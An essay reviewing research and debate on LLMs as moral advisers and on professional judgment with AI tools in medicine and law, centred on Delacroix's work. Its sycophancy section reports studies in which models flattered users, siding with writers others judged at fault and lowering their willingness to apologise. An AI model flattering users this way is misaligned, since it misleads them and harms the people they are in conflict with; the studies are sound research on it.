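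There is also a case for putting numbers on moral doubt. William MacAskill and other philosophers have worked out how a person might assign a probability to each of several moral views, multiply it by how much is at stake on that view, and choose the option with the best total. Delacroix and colleagues accept that such methods give an individual a principled way to decide, but object that the methods favour convergence over the conversations in which a community works out its standards. Although this objection doesn't show that moral doubt can't be given a number, it does show what the number would leave out, because a probability covers only the moral views that someone has already thought to include.

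### What experiments have found

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in Britain on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the advice they saw.

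In the first study, 189 people read either selfish or altruistic advice. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. This gives some support to Delacroix's analogy between LLMs and human partners, at least for short written advice.

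In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, chatted with a model called "AdviceAI", and answered again after seeing its advice on the dilemma. Before giving that advice, AdviceAI gave half of them useless tips, such as daily interpretive dance for someone whose teammates were not doing their share of the work. These people thought poorly of it, but Landes and colleagues found no sign that its later advice influenced them less. Answers moved by 18.5 points on average, counting movement in either direction.

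In the third study, with 663 people, all the advice recommended the selfish option, but the researchers varied whether it came with sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that an underpriced laptop might become sentient and feel unappreciated. Advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation, which moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an LLM whenever its advice "seems good enough". This is probably a little too strong, because the version without reasons restated the dilemma, including the $300 offer, which is the main reason for breaking the promise. Participants could therefore have supplied the argument themselves.

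If people do defer in this way, premature formalisation is a more serious danger, because a definite answer could end a person's thinking even when the answer has no support. But these studies hardly involve moral perception. The written dilemmas already stated everything that mattered, so participants, unlike the doctors in the virtual consulting room, had nothing to notice.

Cheng and colleagues come closer in their research on sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to flatter users and agree with them. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every writer to be at fault, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The flattered group rated themselves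 about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a similar experiment with 804 people and hypothetical disputes.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. If the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example had consulted such a model, she might have read that her feelings were entirely understandable, and nothing about how things looked to the younger woman. The finding is the best evidence so far that an LLM can draw attention away from someone who matters morally. But it comes from an exploratory analysis of the models' replies, and the researchers did not test what users went on to notice.

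All these effects appeared within a single session, and Landes and colleagues say the ones they found may be short-lived. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, looked for lasting change. They built one version of GPT-4o that argued from moral rules (deontology) and another that argued from overall consequences (utilitarianism). The 124 participants in their first study judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the two versions, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

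The researchers used a standard method that compares two kinds of dilemma to give each person a utilitarian score and a deontological score. Suppose a participant rejects 90% of harmful acts when the harm brings no overall benefit, and 60% when it does. Her utilitarian score is the difference, 0.3. Her deontological score is 0.6 divided by 0.7 (one minus the utilitarian score), or about 0.86. One score can rise without the other falling.

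Each version raised the score for its own doctrine and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one, both large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the shifts also affected how people judged social and political policies.

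Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign of "deep internalization". The persistence does make it unlikely that people were merely being polite to the machine, but they saw the same dilemmas each time and may have remembered their answers. Both models also argued for one doctrine across 20 discussions, which ordinary chatbots don't do. The result shows that an LLM can change moral judgments for at least two weeks, but not that everyday use does so or that people come to see new situations differently.

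There is even less evidence that LLMs narrow the range of users' moral opinions. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that when LLMs imitate members of different social groups, the opinions they express on social issues vary much less than those of real people. This finding concerns what the models write and does not show that readers come to agree. In the simulated group discussions of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an LLM instructed to be neutral pulled like-minded groups back from extreme views. A model adapted to the user's profile had the strongest influence on opinions. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that much depends on which models people use, since two models with different principles moved their users' views further apart. Delacroix's fear of standardisation is most plausible if nearly everyone talks to similar models.

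### The case for LLMs as moral company

Other philosophers expect LLMs to improve moral reflection. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a hypothetical adviser called iSAGE, an LLM trained on a person's own writing, conversations and past decisions. It would show her which values her behaviour reveals and how they have changed over the years. Like Delacroix, Giubilini and colleagues believe that values keep developing. They also criticise earlier proposals for a "Socratic" assistant, which questions users about their views, because its emphasis on logical rigour could leave too little room for emotion. This criticism is close to Delacroix's complaint about premature formalisation. However, iSAGE would learn from what a person has already noticed and cared about, so it seems a poor guide to what she overlooks.

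Willis (2026), in *Bridging the Divide*, argues that LLMs can offer "low-risk epistemic spaces", where people rehearse arguments and explore opposing views without endangering a friendship. These resemble transitional conversational spaces, although Willis emphasises testing reasons, while Delacroix is at least as interested in what comes before them. The low risk also has a drawback. A friend's offence shows you something about what you said, and you lose that with a model because it has no feelings at stake.

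Delacroix agrees that LLMs could help, and most of *Designing with Uncertainty* is about how. An interface could show how different moral outlooks interpret the same situation, help a user develop a thought she cannot yet express well, and present its own replies as open to revision. Delacroix does not want every LLM to work like this, and she insists that such tools should prepare people for meeting others in person, not replace those meetings. In the Copenhagen abstract she adds that designers can change how an LLM expresses uncertainty, which is hard to do with a stubborn person.

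The flattery experiments support her on this point, because people who talked with the non-flattering model were more willing to repair their relationships afterwards. But participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted that model more and were keener to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' immediate reactions therefore has a reason to keep the flattery.

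## Professional judgment and the design of AI tools, 2025 to 2026

Doctors, teachers and judges are better placed than most users to demand LLMs that don't flatter them. They owe duties to people outside the conversation, and they can agree on what they want from a tool through professional bodies, training courses and meetings. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix and colleagues add that professions have unwritten norms as well as written codes, and that their members keep revising these norms by discussing cases. If professionals use LLMs in those discussions, the way the LLMs express uncertainty could affect the norms as well as individual decisions.

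### The patient who keeps coming back

The main medical example in *Beyond Quantification* is a patient whose repeated vague complaints might be signs of domestic abuse. If a diagnostic system reported that one in eight patients with this pattern of visits had a violent partner, the doctor would learn something important. But she would not know whether this patient was one of them, and she would still have to decide what to ask and what to put in the record.

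Delacroix and colleagues suggest that the system might instead write, "This consultation pattern warrants attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms", and invite the doctor to consider giving the patient more time to talk. For teachers, they propose a "contestability indicator". It would separate comments on technical faults in a pupil's writing from those that depend on a culturally contested interpretation, and add open questions to encourage other readings.

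The system still needs a rule for when to show the doctor the suggested message, and somebody has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each case of abuse it catches. The message's wording is also so tactful that a busy doctor might not realise it concerns violence.

### Emily's drive for a second opinion

In *The art of AI conversation*, Delacroix describes a British GP she calls Emily. A patient and his family reacted angrily on the phone when Emily advised them to wait for more test results. Emily knew he had struggled to get support for his children, who have special needs, and worried that her defensive reaction had made him feel even more abandoned. Her colleagues were busy, so she talked it over with ChatGPT. Afterwards she could explain better what had gone wrong and felt more confident about what to do next. Delacroix heard the story from GPs, according to her article for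 King's College London.

In a delicate conversation, people often express doubt so that others feel able to speak. A doctor discussing end-of-life care, for example, might tell the family that she is unsure what would be best. Delacroix calls this a humility marker and wants LLMs to express doubt for the same reason. If ChatGPT had told Emily with complete certainty how to handle such calls, she might have concluded that there was only one right way.

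Delacroix attributes Emily's progress to the way ChatGPT expressed uncertainty, but she does not reproduce the conversation. Emily's confidence is weak evidence for this claim, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattering models also made people more certain that they were in the right. ChatGPT also had only Emily's side of the call. Delacroix has a better answer to the objection that Emily should have waited for a colleague. She argues that the realistic alternative was no immediate conversation.

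### Judges and the people in front of them

Delacroix applies the argument to courts in *Moral Perception and Uncertainty Expression in LLM-Augmented Judicial Practice* (2025). Companies already refine LLMs by asking people to rate replies and training the model on the ratings. Delacroix cites her paper on judicial practice when she suggests that the same technique could support "truly participatory interfaces", unlike search engines that adapt to a profile of each user. Judges could use such an interface to shape how a model expresses doubt about a case.

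Some judges already consult LLMs. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of words such as "landscaping". Using ChatGPT this way assumes that a word has one correct meaning and that a capable model can supply it. On Delacroix's view, the assumption that there is one correct meaning is the more dangerous, because making the model more accurate would not correct it.

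The philosopher Janna van Grunsven is more pessimistic in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026). She argues that modern law, at its best, teaches people to see others as persons. Modern law grew partly out of revulsion at state torture. Laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act bring disabled people into workplaces where others meet them, and a judge who must face a defendant may notice that a general rule does not fit him.

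Automated systems threaten this, in her view, because they depend on what people can turn into data. They also learn from past rulings and so apply old attitudes to new cases, whereas human judges mature, change their minds and eventually retire. The EU's AI Act reserves the final decision for a human, but van Grunsven doubts this is enough, since people tend to defer to algorithms.

She does not idealise human judges. In the ten years after the disabilities act took effect, 92% of court cases ended in the employer's favour. She therefore accepts that AI might serve as a "debiasing sparring partner", and she thinks Delacroix's transitional conversational spaces are worth exploring.

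Van Grunsven mostly has in mind systems that predict or recommend a decision, while Delacroix has in mind systems that a judge talks with. They also differ about perception. Van Grunsven thinks it depends on being affected by another living person, while Delacroix emphasises what people learn from talking with others who notice different things. If van Grunsven is right, a good interface could help a judge think back over a hearing, but it could not make up for the loss of an in-person hearing.

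British judges seem to share some of her concern. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, report three focus groups held in 2025 with 12 judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. The judges wanted humans to keep making decisions such as whether to take children into care, and several said that people accept losing a case more easily if a human has heard them. They were more willing to let AI settle small claims or handle routine requests. One was certain that AI could save a tenth of the judge's time by summarising the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. That use is very different from Emily's conversation, and a suggested answer at the start of a case could lead judges to stop asking the questions that Delacroix wants them to keep considering.

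### Changing how a system expresses doubt

Delacroix and colleagues propose participatory refinement, in which a professional community repeatedly revises how a system expresses uncertainty. In the abuse example, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when the system should raise a concern and in what words. Suppose they start with a trigger of five visits in six months, then narrow it after finding that most alerts are about people with chronic illnesses. A patient advocate points out that a violent partner might read the patient's record, so they move the message to a screen that only the doctor sees. They meet again when new cases raise further questions.

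Participatory refinement differs from personal settings, which let a doctor who finds the alerts annoying switch them off for herself without anyone else learning why. It also differs from active learning, a standard technique that selects the most informative examples for people to label, often those where the model's predictions are least certain. The labels make the model more accurate, but they usually come from a fixed list, such as "abuse" and "no abuse". The group in the example could invent a new category, such as "safe to ask about but unsafe to record". Software for participatory refinement would have to collect the group's changes, track how different wordings perform in different settings and help people compare the alternatives.

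All of this requires a system with what Delacroix calls tinkerability. In her article for King's College London, she writes that a professional community should be able to experiment with how a tool communicates uncertainty and which information it puts first, as well as with ordinary preferences. The best configuration depends on the task. A doctor comparing diagnostic tests needs to know that an answer may be incomplete, whereas Emily needed replies that kept her thinking.

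The ensemble interface goes back to Delacroix's 2022 paper on "diachronic interpretability", in which she asks whether people will still be able to interpret a machine learning system years after its introduction. This requires both an intelligible system and people who have kept up the habit of questioning it. She therefore called for "ensemble contestability" features. Engineers often combine several models into an ensemble and use averaging or voting to get a single, more accurate answer. An ensemble interface would show users the separate answers.

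*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the question of whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers an ambulance as an example of a hard case. If a judge put this question to three models, the first answer might be that an ambulance is plainly a vehicle and must stay out. The second might be that the ban targets ordinary traffic and that an ambulance is not a "vehicle" in this sense. The third might be that an ambulance is a vehicle, but that an emergency excuses the driver. From a majority vote, the judge would learn only that the ambulance may enter. From the separate answers, she would also learn that the two in the majority give different reasons. The difference matters if an ambulance crew drives into the park to eat lunch, which the second answer would allow and the third would not.

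The ensemble interface helps only if the models differ for good reasons. Models trained on similar text may overlook the same things, and a disagreement may only mean that one of them has the law wrong. A judge could also pick the answer she already preferred. Supporters of LLMs in legal interpretation hope the models will stop judges from shopping among dictionaries for a convenient definition, but an ensemble interface would let judges shop among the models' answers instead.

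Still, an ensemble would address a concern raised in the focus groups. The UK Supreme Court usually sits with five judges, partly to allow for a plurality of opinions, and one participant in the study by Solovey and colleagues presumed that there would be "no point" in this with AI. An ensemble that shows three answers side by side would restore some of that plurality, but not the discussions the justices hold about a case before and after the hearing.

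### Given values or values under revision

AI developers use "alignment" to mean making a system act in accordance with human values or intentions. Delacroix worries that this approach can treat those values as settled. A profession with teleological plasticity keeps questioning its own aims, so she wants tools that help its members continue to do that.

In 2023, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed instead that LLMs should follow norms of good conversation, which they drew from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. These norms vary with the purpose of the conversation. A scientific exchange should be based on evidence, for instance, while a political one also requires civility and tolerance. Delacroix and colleagues consider such work valuable, but object that it treats communicating doubt as a problem designers can solve by building better models. They want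 professional communities to develop the categories of doubt themselves.

In practice the two approaches overlap. An engineer has to make the system follow whatever a committee of doctors decides, and the system is then aligned with a fixed set of values until the next meeting. Participatory refinement changes who chooses those values and how often they can revise them. It also needs outside limits, because a profession can revise its tools for its own convenience. Doctors who are tired of alerts might vote for fewer of them, which would leave patients with violent partners less protected. Patient advocates on the committee could object, and developers could build in a minimum standard that no committee can remove.

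### Do professionals lose skill?

Delacroix and colleagues warn that a narrow focus on measurable doubt could weaken professionals' perception. No study has tested this directly, but there is some evidence that a perceptual skill can decline when a machine does part of the task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced a tool to help doctors detect polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the tool, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

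The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the difference. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a newer prospective trial, also describes the evidence as scarce and adds that recent studies of everyday practice have questioned how much these tools help.

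Finding a polyp resembles moral perception in that the doctor has to notice something before she can reason about it. The Polish result therefore gives modest support to Delacroix's worry, but it raises a problem for her remedy. If a message tells a doctor to think about family dynamics, she doesn't have to notice the issue herself, much as she doesn't have to spot polyps unaided when she uses the detection tool. She might become worse at recognising abuse in patients who trigger no message. An open question, such as what else could explain these visits, would leave more of the noticing to her, but it would be less help to a doctor who had no suspicion.

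The judges in the focus groups had similar fears. One said that judges notice things that do not fit when they browse the original documents, and may miss them if they rely on an AI summary. Another worried that junior judges who generate model answers would never learn to criticise them. One participant imagined a randomised trial that gave half the judges AI assistance and compared how often each group's decisions went to appeal. Another objected that it would take 500 years to collect enough data. Appeals would also be a poor measure of moral perception, because a judge can overlook something important about a person who never appeals.

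### Regulation first, or design first?

In November 2025 *The BMJ* began a series on AI in medical consultations. The first article, *Generative AI and the changing dynamics of clinical consultations* (Fraile Navarro, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), which Delacroix co-authored, introduced the idea of "triadic care", in which doctor, patient and AI jointly shape the consultation. According to BMJ Group's *AI is a third party in the consultation room, say experts*, Sandeep Reddy and colleagues warned in an accompanying editorial on governance that many healthcare institutions were using AI without adequate oversight, at significant risk to patients. They wanted institutions to set up governance before widespread use, companies to be open about how their products perform after release, and professional bodies to require training in AI.

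Delacroix, Richard Lehman and Fraile Navarro replied in *The BMJ* with "Regulation Cannot Fix Poor Design". In her account for King's College London, Delacroix accepts that regulation is necessary but objects to putting it first, because this treats professionals as passive recipients of protection. She argues that commercial incentives will probably have determined the design by the time the rules arrive.

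Delacroix has a point about timing. Navarro (2025), in *When AI is in the room*, reports that two-thirds of American physicians used AI tools, up from 38% a year earlier. In *Regulating AI in healthcare*, BMJ Group doubts whether regulators can keep pace as the NHS moves from small pilots to use across the whole system. But Reddy and colleagues called for urgent action and gave professional bodies part of the work. Delacroix's own plan may also need regulation, since a company that profits from a standard product has little reason to let doctors alter it. A hospital could make adjustable settings a condition of purchase, but a small GP practice has hardly any bargaining power. Data trusts, her earlier scheme for collective control, faced a similar difficulty because they needed many members and a change in the law.

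Adjustable tools could also shift blame onto their users. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that keeping a doctor in charge of an AI system moves responsibility for its safety from the developer to the doctor. In their example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule that the doctor believes is harmless. She can accept the result and risk unnecessary treatment, or override it and have to justify her decision. A message about family dynamics could put a GP in the same position. If she ignored the message and the patient later came to harm, a lawyer could cite it as a warning. If doctors had helped to write the message, the developer might say that the doctors were responsible for its wording.

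### Time, money and trials

Delacroix and colleagues admit that organisations usually buy AI to save time, whereas participatory refinement takes time. They reply that medicine, education and the courts depend on people continuing to question what they are doing, so the meetings are "essential infrastructure". This is a good reason to fund the meetings, but they do not say who should. Finding the time would also be hard. Emily turned to ChatGPT because her colleagues had no time for one conversation, and a standing committee would need many. The people with time to attend might be senior doctors or technology enthusiasts, who may not know what a GP needs at the end of a long day.

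An easier first step might be to record how doctors already respond to AI suggestions. Navarro proposes an "AI involvement" field in electronic records, where a doctor notes why she accepted, changed or rejected a suggestion. A committee could look for patterns in these notes before deciding what to change. Users can also do some tinkering without a company's permission, because they can already instruct a general-purpose LLM to ask questions before it gives an opinion. But they cannot make the company retrain the model on what a whole profession has learned.

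Invitations to reflect may help professionals or merely slow them down. A trial could compare doctors who receive a risk estimate, an open question or no message, and then test them all on new cases without the system. The scenario with Tom and his father already provides a way to measure whether GPs notice a child at risk. Neither Delacroix nor her co-authors have reported such a trial of participatory refinement or an ensemble interface. King's College London lists a project that compares ways of encouraging people to contest machine learning systems, and a seminar in February 2026 presented early findings from another project on ethically loaded conversations with LLMs. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funds Delacroix's current work on participatory infrastructure and the communication of uncertainty.

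### Who sets an agent's remit?

Delacroix's latest concern is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people with little supervision. *Beyond Quantification* warns that doubt may disappear as one agent passes work to another. Suppose one agent summarises the visits of the patient in the abuse example as "vague symptoms, tests normal", and a second uses the summary to book a routine appointment in six weeks. Each agent has done its job, but the doctor's unease has been lost without anyone deciding it was unimportant. An interface that expresses doubt well would not help, because no doctor was looking at it when the second agent made the booking.

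People therefore need a say, before agents act, in what the agents may do and when they must stop and ask. Delacroix's centre at King's College London has scheduled a one-day event for 3 February 2027, "Who sets the agent's remit?", on what it would take for people to question and change the remit of agents that act for them. Unlike a data trustee, an AI agent cannot owe anyone a fiduciary duty, so the law would have to place that duty on the company that supplies the agent or the organisation that uses it.
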